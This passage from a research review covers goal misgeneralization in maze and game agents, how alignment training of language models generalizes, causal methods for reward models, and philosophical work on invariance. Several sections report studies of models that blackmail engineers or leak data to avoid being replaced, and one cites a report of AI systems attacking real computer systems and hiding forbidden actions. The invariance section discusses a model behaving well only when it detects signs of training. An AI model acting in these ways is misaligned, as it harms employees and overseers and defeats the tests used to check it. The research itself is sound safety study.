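The study compared three training methods. Domain randomization, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed mixture. Prioritized level replay also samples from the mixture, but it stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also randomly edits stored levels and keeps the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could move a wall or the mouse's starting point, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

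The last two methods need the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. One version used the highest return the agent had achieved there. The other calculated the true maximum with a search algorithm, which is practical only in worlds this simple. This second version serves as a proxy for better estimators than currently exist.

A threshold of 10% is surprisingly high. In Cheese in the Corner, each round of training used 256 new levels for 128 steps each, so 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, the mouse sees roughly 15,000 in which the cheese is within reach but away from the corner. With domain randomization, it still learned to go to the corner. Those levels were enough to rule out the corner as the goal, but they had too little weight in the average over all training levels.

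With the same 1% share of distinguishing levels, all the regret-based methods succeeded in this world, and some succeeded with a smaller share. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In the two cheese worlds, that smallest share meant sampling only about 16 distinguishing levels during all of training, but ACCEL could store those levels and edit them to make more.

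Longer training with ordinary domain randomization was only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents trained this way gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The thresholds also depend on how prominent the rival goal is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally repeats the dish's position six times and gives the cheese's position once. With a single copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even when levels that distinguish the two goals were rare. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. We therefore cannot use the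 2% that sufficed in CoinRun to predict how much variety another task needs.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped return against the position of the cheese and found that some of the successful agents still had blind spots, positions where they failed to collect the cheese.

### When regret is badly estimated

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best return from experience. The problem went away when it used exact regret. In a level with few chests, an agent that chases keys will rarely do well. Suppose it could open three chests but has never opened more than one. Its best return so far is then about the same as its usual return, so the estimated regret is close to zero, and the method discards a level that the agent needs to train on. Prioritized replay was less affected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became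 a disadvantage because it let the biased estimates misdirect its search more.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe how two common regret estimators tend to overlook hard levels. One relies on the agent's best return in a level, so it misses levels where the agent has never done well. The other averages only the times the agent did better than expected, although hard levels mostly produce results that are worse than expected. In their example, most random mazes with a key and a locked door can be solved without the key, and the estimators tend to overlook the few that require it. Their replacement scores a level by how far the results fall short of the highest return the agent's own value estimates predicted along the way. Training with it selected harder levels and produced better agents.

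Mead and colleagues' work is about difficulty, however, and may not carry over to rival goals. Value estimates can be too high in unsolvable levels, so they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. A mouse that always runs to the corner may never reach cheese placed elsewhere, except by accident, in which case the rule would discard the levels that could correct the mouse's behaviour.

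Scoring levels by success rate instead of estimated regret has a similar drawback. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that rewards in driving mostly follow rare events, such as a collision or reaching the destination, which makes regret estimates noisy, and treats the success rate as a workable alternative. The usual score is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It is highest at 50% and is zero for a level in which the agent always fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this score in connection with goal misgeneralization.

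### Choosing a goal without new reward labels

The methods so far all need rewards in the distinguishing levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to do without them. They call their method ACE, for "algorithm for concept extrapolation", and it has much in common with the earlier work by Teney and colleagues in which several models learned to solve one task in different ways. It works as follows:

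1. Train an agent as usual, with the coin always at the right-hand end.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, and record what it sees but give it no rewards.
3. Compare these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and construct two candidate reward functions. Here, one turned out to reward reaching the coin and the other reaching the right-hand end.
4. Show a person one typical picture for each candidate and ask which is correct.
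5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version skips the fourth step and maximizes the average of the two candidates. The table gives the share of 50,000 test levels in which each agent collected the coin.

| Agent | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
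| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that always goes right collects more than half the coins by accident, so scores need to be compared with that baseline. Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement because ACE beat the baseline by 16.2 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.6. ACE still missed 28% of the coins, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong. However, there is some direct evidence that the goal changed. In one level, the ACE agent went back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

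The best score also used new information about the reward, because a person picked the right one of the two candidates. That choice added only one bit, but the original training had not settled it. Without that choice, the gain over the standard agent was 6.3 points. The paper does not compare ACE with an agent that practised in the new levels while still pursuing the old goal, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra practice. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to find out how it arrives at two such useful candidates, or whether it would in a more complicated game.

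### Reachable and correctly rewarded

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can reach distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels favours the intended goal. Developers need not know the rival goal in advance. The experiments support the first assumption. The regret-based methods failed, as ordinary training did, when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels and edits could not create any. Even when the original mixture contained none, ACCEL succeeded if its edits could move the cheese anywhere. ACE relaxes the second assumption but not the first, because it still needs levels in which the coin and the end of the level are apart.

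Correct rewards are easy to provide in a maze, where a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but harder when people must judge unusual cases, as in the alignment training of language models. Minimax-regret training may even make reward errors more harmful. Under ordinary training, an error in one level in 100,000 would hardly matter. But if the reward function wrongly rewards going to the corner instead of the cheese in that level, an agent that goes to the cheese there has high measured regret, so minimax-regret training will select the level and train the agent to go to the corner in it.

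Even in a simple game, training can fail to cover situations the agent will meet later. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world with monsters and shields it could pick up for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present almost throughout. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which put it in a situation it had rarely encountered in training, and it went on collecting shields it no longer needed. Training with 100-step episodes fixed the problem because the agent then spent time in a world without monsters.

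Outside games, developers may not know what to vary, and a simulator can vary only the features they thought to include. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" would have earned the same approval every time. Training could have distinguished them only if somebody had thought to include a situation in which she wanted to stay at home. Shah and colleagues call features that stayed constant during the training period "fixed", and their other examples include cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war.

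## Language models: alignment training and its off-distribution effects

Developers cannot list every situation a language model will meet, so they depend on training that carries over from the situations they did include. They first train the model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and later on examples of how it should behave (alignment training). In the main experiments on how alignment training generalizes, researchers vary the training data and then measure behaviour far from those data. These experiments therefore bear on the same question as IRM and causal identification, though they use neither. Causal methods appear mostly in work on reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

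### Same fine-tuning data, different values

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents, called model specs or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. They usually then fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

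In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, on different documents. Both sets of documents explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on chats that expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

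This directly demonstrates underdetermination. The fine-tuning data were the same, so the difference must come from the documents. The cheese chats do not determine what the model learns, because they fit at least two values and also fit a liking only for certain cheeses. Rerunning the fine-tuning with new random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, might have missed this ambiguity, because every run would start from the same pretrained model.

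Li and colleagues tested whether the documents alone had taught the values by training models on the documents and then on general instructions without the cheese chats. Those models showed the values less strongly, so the chats did contribute, and the documents determined which values they strengthened. Because the documents are training data too, the experiment shows only that the fine-tuning data do not determine the value, not that the same is true of all the training data together.

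Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data were single questions and answers, with no tools or long documents. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a system with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. The table gives the share of tests in which two Alibaba models took a harmful action.

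| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents had a very large effect on the first model and a moderate effect on the second. They also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. However, fine-tuning on up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning brought Qwen3 close to zero without any spec documents. Either enough of these examples can replace the documents, or the test was too easy to show a difference between the two methods.

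In another comparison, three specs shared five rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes justified a harmful act by reinterpreting the rules to allow it. Qwen2.5 did so 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with more detailed subrules and 2% with explanations of what the rules were for. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A rule can fit several purposes, much as a set of examples can fit several values, and the explanations seem to have excluded some of those purposes.

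### Training near the test and far from it

Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which kinds of training remove this behaviour and which also improve behaviour in other situations. Nearly all the safety training for those models had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar agentic setting the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, including science fiction about AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often in one test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

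They began with the obvious remedy, which was to train on scenarios much like the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant has an unethical way to achieve its goal, such as sabotaging a rival system, and never takes it. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Then they generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. This worked much better:

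| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, plain answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, answers with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues selected both the plain and the reasoned answers so that the assistant always behaved well. The two sets differed mainly in how the assistant explained itself, so training on good actions alone evidently did not fully determine off-distribution behaviour, and adding good reasons helped to determine it.

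Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out automated audits, which look for a much wider range of problems. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a test less useful for detecting misbehaviour without making the model much better in general.

Training on the advice data did generalise. In these chats, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. A model trained on this small dataset matched the result of one trained on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and did better in an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was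 19%.

The advice chats differ greatly from the test in format, but arguably not in content. "Achieve the goal" and "achieve the goal within the norms" lead to different advice in each chat, so the chats count as distinguishing situations in the sense used for the mazes. That may be why so few of them were enough. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

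In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. The benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks targeting harmlessness.

Broader training environments also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions to simple chat tasks, along with descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task, and left the users' harmful requests unchanged. Performance on the agentic tests then improved faster, by a small but significant amount. A likely reason is that the original tasks always paired safe behaviour with a plain chat format, and the additions broke that link, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

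### When documents made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well in fictional scenarios and another on documents about AI systems that choose badly. The third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks.

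On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most chat tests, whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference. The three copies had about the same average score across the agentic tests. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents describing bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents describing good behaviour, and the researchers had no good explanation.

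Several differences could account for the gap between this result and the other two. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices, not a spec that the model was meant to follow. The later training contained no safety examples, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents worked far better when fine-tuning on good behaviour followed. Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, which may have preserved an effect that training on mathematics and code would have worn away. OpenAI also used only one collection of documents. Its result therefore doesn't show that such documents never help, but their influence depends on what they contain and on the training that follows.

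### Predicting what else training will change

Training a model to follow one value also changes how it treats other values. For example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that models trained to be warmer made more errors and agreed too readily with users. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict such side effects before training.

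They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 49 values, they fine-tuned a separate copy of every model, once on pairs of better and worse responses and once on demonstrations. They tested the results on 11,188 dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be a model's average score for following value v₂ before training on value v₁, and a′ its score afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of v₁ on v₂ is then

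(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the remaining gap and counts as 0.5, while a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 counts as −0.5.

The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted the measured effect of one value on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Methods based on the model's activations predicted it better, and the best reached a correlation of 0.45. One such method records the activations while the model processes responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, and uses the average difference as a vector for that value. No measure of similarity could exceed a correlation of 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effect of v₁ on v₂ can differ from the effect of v₂ on v₁.

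A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Developers could use it to anticipate some likely side effects, but not to predict how a model will act in a particular dilemma. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. Models trained on values with more similar vectors were more likely to keep to those values after somebody inserted a contrary reply into the conversation as if the model had written it (correlation 0.43).

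Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports in the December post *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment without an error rate, but it comes from people who see failures as well as published successes. It is also compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which appeared seven months earlier. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over by trying many variants, and their first attempt helped only narrowly. Lindsey lists the need to anticipate how training will shape alignment among the reasons for the team's new priorities.

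### Causal methods for reward models

Invariance has a more direct role in learning from human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to score the chosen answers higher, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will learn to write long answers whether or not the length helps.

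Collecting more comparisons from the same source does not solve this. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a simple class of models that learn directly from preferences. A spurious feature such as length can predict the winner directly, or it can correlate with another feature that does, such as thoroughness. Both links are properties of the data distribution, so they remain however large the sample is. The symptom in the toxin model kept its weight for the same reason. One remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature.

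A method called Crome, from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, creates such data without requiring a list of spurious features:

1. A language model names the attributes that ought to determine quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the better version counts as preferred.
2. Pairs of answers are attached to an unrelated question and labelled as ties. Two answers about pruning roses are equally useless to somebody who asks about income tax, so neither should score higher for being longer.
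3. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the method keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

Write r for the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training then minimizes

−Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse) − (λ/2)·Σ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)].

The first sum covers the original preferences and the rewritten answers, and the second covers the ties. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. A tie contributes 0.69 to the loss when its two answers have equal scores and 1.13 when the scores differ by 2, so the second sum pushes tied answers towards equal scores.

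The table shows how often three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, ranked the right answer higher on the RewardBench benchmark. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Difficult chats | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |

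With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, Crome's overall lead over RRM shrank to 1.1 points, and Crome scored 3.1 points lower than RRM on difficult chats. A second benchmark makes changes that should not matter, such as paraphrasing the text or adding irrelevant material. Crome was more accurate than RRM on both benchmarks, but its accuracy was still 19.78% lower on this one than on RewardBench, nearly as large a drop as RRM's 21.54%.

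The causal part of Srivastava and colleagues' method assumes that quality depends on the named attributes in the same way regardless of who writes or judges the answers. IRM tries to find such stability by comparing environments, but their method does not. If the language model overlooks an important attribute, the objective will not reveal the omission. Their theorem also assumes perfect rewrites, in which changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, although they note that making an answer clearer can change its length. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), an exactly invariant reward model cannot be learned without counterfactual data, meaning the same answer with only the spurious feature changed. Rewritten answers only approximate such data.

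Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, instead divide the reward model's internal representation into two parts. The model predicts the reward from one part, which they call causal, and the other part is trained to contain no information that predicts the reward. In one experiment, they added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On test data from the same source, where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, this manipulation lowered a standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and their model's by 1.7 points.

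That is a large improvement, but calling the method "causal" overstates what it does. A spurious phrase that predicts preferences in training helps the part that predicts the reward, and the objective pushes the phrase out of the other part. Only a limit on how much information the reward-predicting part can carry counts against keeping the phrase there. An earlier method that relied on such a limit lost 4.0 points, so the limit may explain much of the gain.

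Another attempt applies V-REx, the penalty on unequal errors, to safety training. Models often refuse a harmful request when it is worded plainly but comply when it is disguised. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat each way of wording a request as an environment. They found that training can reduce the ordinary penalty by making the model worse in the environment where it does better. Suppose the error is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions, which a program can grade reliably, and 0.5 on open-ended ones. Raising the first error to 0.2 reduces the variance from 0.04 to 0.0225, just as lowering the second to 0.4 would. If the penalty's weight is above about 2.9, raising the multiple-choice error in this way also lowers the total objective.

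Wang and colleagues therefore treat the multiple-choice error as a fixed target and penalize only how far the open-ended error is from it. They report a 33.49% gain in consistency outside the training distribution. Their version still requires someone to decide in advance which environment to trust.

### Shifting behaviour and fixing it

There is good evidence that training can reliably shift off-distribution behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark, longer audits and models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight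 hours each. People had already identified all ten failures and could measure them.

Training fixes the behaviour only if every model it might produce behaves acceptably across the relevant range of situations, including untested ones. None of these experiments establishes that, and in several the failure rate was still well above zero on the test itself. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from one source, its failure rate on that source is probably below 0.3%, but the result sets no such limit for other kinds of scenarios.

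Two released models illustrate the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was not, scored 0% on the same family of tests. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 far from the training distribution. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the training data caused this, but it does show that models with nearly identical test results can have different dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee that it is safe in other situations. They also found that Opus 4.5, which is itself Claude, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks.

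The doubt remains for later systems. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Audits that rely on what a model writes may also become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

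## Whether invariance removes the ambiguity or moves it to the choice of environments

A relation can hold in three hospitals and fail in a fourth, so calling it "stable" is incomplete until someone specifies the changes under which it must hold. With invariance methods, the developer makes that choice, and it can determine which rule the method selects.

### Stable under which changes?

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, James Woodward (2000) calls invariance "a relative matter", because most relations survive some changes and not others. Even an accidental generalization survives many changes. Woodward's example is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes. This would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else or China had had a different leader, so comparing environments that differed only in such ways would not expose it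 as accidental. Putting a penny in the pocket would expose it, because the penny would not turn into a dime. Woodward therefore gives special weight to interventions on the variables that a relation connects. An explanatory relation must survive some of these interventions, but need not survive all of them.

Environments in machine learning are often just different places or years, so the right interventions may be missing. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that if the target's own equation never changes, any set of inputs that includes all the target's direct causes and none of its effects is invariant. Narrowing this down to the causes takes two further assumptions. Without one of them, an incomplete set of causes can be invariant. Without the other, a set that includes effects can also be invariant, like exposure and symptom together in the two hospitals that differed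 only in exposure.

Robert Nozick's book *Invariances* (2001) defines an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. Lopez-Paz, who builds on this definition, accepts that it is incomplete without a list of those transformations. In special relativity, for example, observers in relative motion disagree about an object's length but agree about a particular combination of distance and time. Before physicists considered such changes of viewpoint, they had no reason to doubt that length was invariant. Nozick concluded that nobody can know the right list in advance and that scientists revise it along with their theories.

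Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, objected that different transformations make different facts look objective. Moving a bottle preserves its shape and denting it preserves its position, but neither fact is more objective than the other. This is a serious problem for a definition of objectivity, but less so for prediction, where a developer can ask which changes a system is likely to encounter.

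Choosing the environments is still hard. Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who wrote in 2014 that social scientists have no "golden recipe" for it, because defining the population and its relevant subgroups is a major part of their research. Joshua Knobe also points out in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* that no one can check every possible background condition.

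### "Grue" and rules that agree throughout training

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a pure case of this problem in the mid-twentieth century. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally. Sorting the emeralds by country doesn't help, because both statements fit the examined emeralds from every country.

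*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a version for neural networks. One rule tells cats from dogs correctly, and another does the same except that it swaps the labels when the top-left pixel is yellow. If no training picture has a yellow pixel there, the two rules give identical outputs on all the training data, so they have the same error in every training environment and the same IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, however the developers divide the data. The yellow pixel is contrived, but Rosenfeld and colleagues' predictor also follows one rule near the training data and another elsewhere.

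Goodman argued that we can't settle the choice by preferring the simpler rule, because simplicity depends on vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue before the date and green afterwards. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards", and would find our hypothesis the complicated one. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman concluded that the only reason to favour "green" is that the word is entrenched in our practices. The paper also considers an evolutionary explanation, that recognizing green things, unlike grue things, was useful to our ancestors. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), says that people who choose basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect to make bad predictions.

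The two rules agree in every environment, so the environments cannot determine which one a network learns. Its inductive biases lead it to favour one rule over the other, as entrenched vocabulary does for people.

### Features that never vary in training

Suppose that average severity in the toxin model is 10, so that Y is 10 + X₁ plus noise, and that every training record carries a flag F = 1 that will be 0 after deployment. Consider predictors of the form

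X₁ + b + k·F.

In training, only the sum b + k matters, so any pair that adds up to 10 has the same error in every environment, whether the model relies on the constant b or on the flag. If both numbers start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at b = k = 5. After deployment, every prediction is 5 too low.

Any sign that a system is in training could serve as the flag. Developers can vary the signs they know about, for example by making training tasks look like real use. But a sign that reliably marks training has the same value in every training example. If a model can detect such a sign, then "behave well" and "behave well when the sign is present" fit the training data equally well, and comparing training environments can't penalize the second rule. How likely the model is to learn the second rule depends on the learner's inductive bias and on whether a detectable sign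 remains.

A feature whose value varies can cause a different problem if its relation to the label stays the same throughout training. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves under fairly general conditions that its invariance method then selects a rule that uses the feature, because using it lowers the error and incurs no penalty. With the flag, by contrast, the method has no basis for choosing between rules that use it and rules that don't.

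More environments help only if they vary the right things. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with a number γ. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between two environments in the average of any spurious feature. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. For one kind of linear problem, the number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to

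k(d − k) / (|E|·γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of stable ones and |E| the number of environments. Multiplying by |E| gives the total number of samples, which therefore depends on γ and not on how many environments supply them. Halving γ quadruples the total. The formula also requires the environments to vary every spurious direction. A large change in pasture colour, for example, reveals nothing about a camera's watermark.

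Even with good environments, a practical algorithm may fail to find the stable feature. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate amount of data, but would take exponential time. Any fast algorithm that succeeded with the same amount of data would contradict the unproven hardness assumption they adopt. These are worst cases, so they do not show that ordinary datasets are this hard.

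### Discovering environments in pooled data

If choosing environments is so difficult, an algorithm might find them in the data. Lin and colleagues prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. In their example, the shape of a digit agrees with its label 75% of the time in the pooled data, and its colour 85% of the time. Two different processes produce exactly these data:

- Shape is stable at 75%, while colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
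- Colour is stable at 85%, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If the environments are equally large, the pooled distributions are identical, including how often shape and colour are both right, so no algorithm given only the pooled data can determine which feature to keep. Lin and colleagues tested several methods on both versions, using test data in which the unstable feature was right only 10% of the time. One of these methods, EIIL, uses a model trained in the ordinary way to help infer environments.

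| Test accuracy (%) | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, which infers environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, given the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

ERM's two scores fit a rule that followed colour in about 93% of the cases where colour and shape disagreed. EIIL's scores fit a rule that followed shape in nearly 90% of them. Each of these two methods had much the same preference in both versions, so it succeeded in one and failed in the other. Only IRM did well in both, because the environment labels gave it the missing information.

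Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, replaces environment labels with side information, such as the time or place of each observation. It uses this information to search for the division of the data that makes unstable features easiest to detect. The side information must add nothing about the target label once the stable features are known. It must also allow, for every unstable feature, some division of the data across which that feature's relation to the target label changes.

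In one test, models trained on satellite data from other continents had to identify vegetation and other land cover in Africa. ERM was 58.3% accurate, ZIN with location 66.1%, and ZIN with climate variables 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain with climate variables to their violating the first condition, because climate itself helps to predict land cover. A developer needs some causal knowledge to notice this, since testing the first condition directly would require already knowing the stable features.

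Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, use no side information. Their method relies on the tendency of networks to learn shortcuts first:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a separate network on each.
2. Whenever one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, usually replace that example's label with the wrong answer. This pushes both networks further towards the shortcut.
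3. Put every example that either network gets wrong into one environment and the rest into another.
4. Train a new model that minimizes the error of its worst group, where each group combines a label with an environment.

On Waterbirds, where most waterbirds are pictured over water and most landbirds over land, the final model's accuracy on its worst group was 88.1% with discovered environments, 86.5% with human labels for the backgrounds, and 67.3% with no environment information. Across seven datasets, the average was 78.1% with discovered environments and 70.1% with human ones. That lead comes entirely from a version of Colored MNIST in which the human labels were useless. On the other six datasets, discovered environments averaged 79.5% and human ones 80.1%, which is still impressive for a method that receives no environment labels.

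Instead of using the labels, XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the spurious one. In Pezeshki and colleagues' tests, this was true when shape was the stable feature, and XRM scored 71% and ERM 37%. It was false when colour, which networks learn faster, was stable, and XRM scored 57% and ERM 85%. Something besides the pooled data, perhaps the choice of training settings, must have affected these scores, because an ERM model that scored 85% in the second case must always have followed colour, and that rule would have scored 10% in the first. The reversal still agrees with Lin and colleagues' results, and Pezeshki and colleagues accept that one cannot tell from the training data alone which method to use.

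### Richer outputs than a label

Lopez-Paz still considers invariance the right principle. His November 2026 essay attributes IRM's limited success partly to the difficulty of the optimization and partly to labels that carry only a few bits of information. The label "waterbird" does not show how a classifier reached it. A language model might write that it cannot identify the bird but can see water, which would reveal the shortcut. Lopez-Paz therefore proposes looking for invariance when a model answers a question:

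1. Ask the model which perspectives or circumstances could change the answer.
2. Have it answer from each of them. For a list of symptoms, these could be the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common and keep only that. If they have nothing in common, it should decline to answer.
4. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the result.

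The complaint about labels is only partly convincing. In Lin and colleagues' example, binary labels were enough once IRM was given the environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorems assume unlimited data, so a shortage of information in the labels cannot explain the failures they prove. Written reasoning could still help by offering a different kind of evidence, but only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, as Lopez-Paz acknowledges.

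A more serious objection is that the model now chooses the environments. Any factor it overlooks stays the same in every prompt, so an error that depends on that factor will survive the third step. Lopez-Paz concedes that one model's perspectives cannot expose errors shared by its whole training corpus, and suggests adding other models, retrieved documents and experiments. These would help more with factual questions than with predicting what an agent will do, since a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could give the same reassuring answer from every perspective.

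The essay sketches the procedure without testing it. One fair test would compare it with a majority vote among answers to a single prompt, using the same amount of computation. If varying the perspective did not improve accuracy, that would count against the proposal.

### Enough varied data

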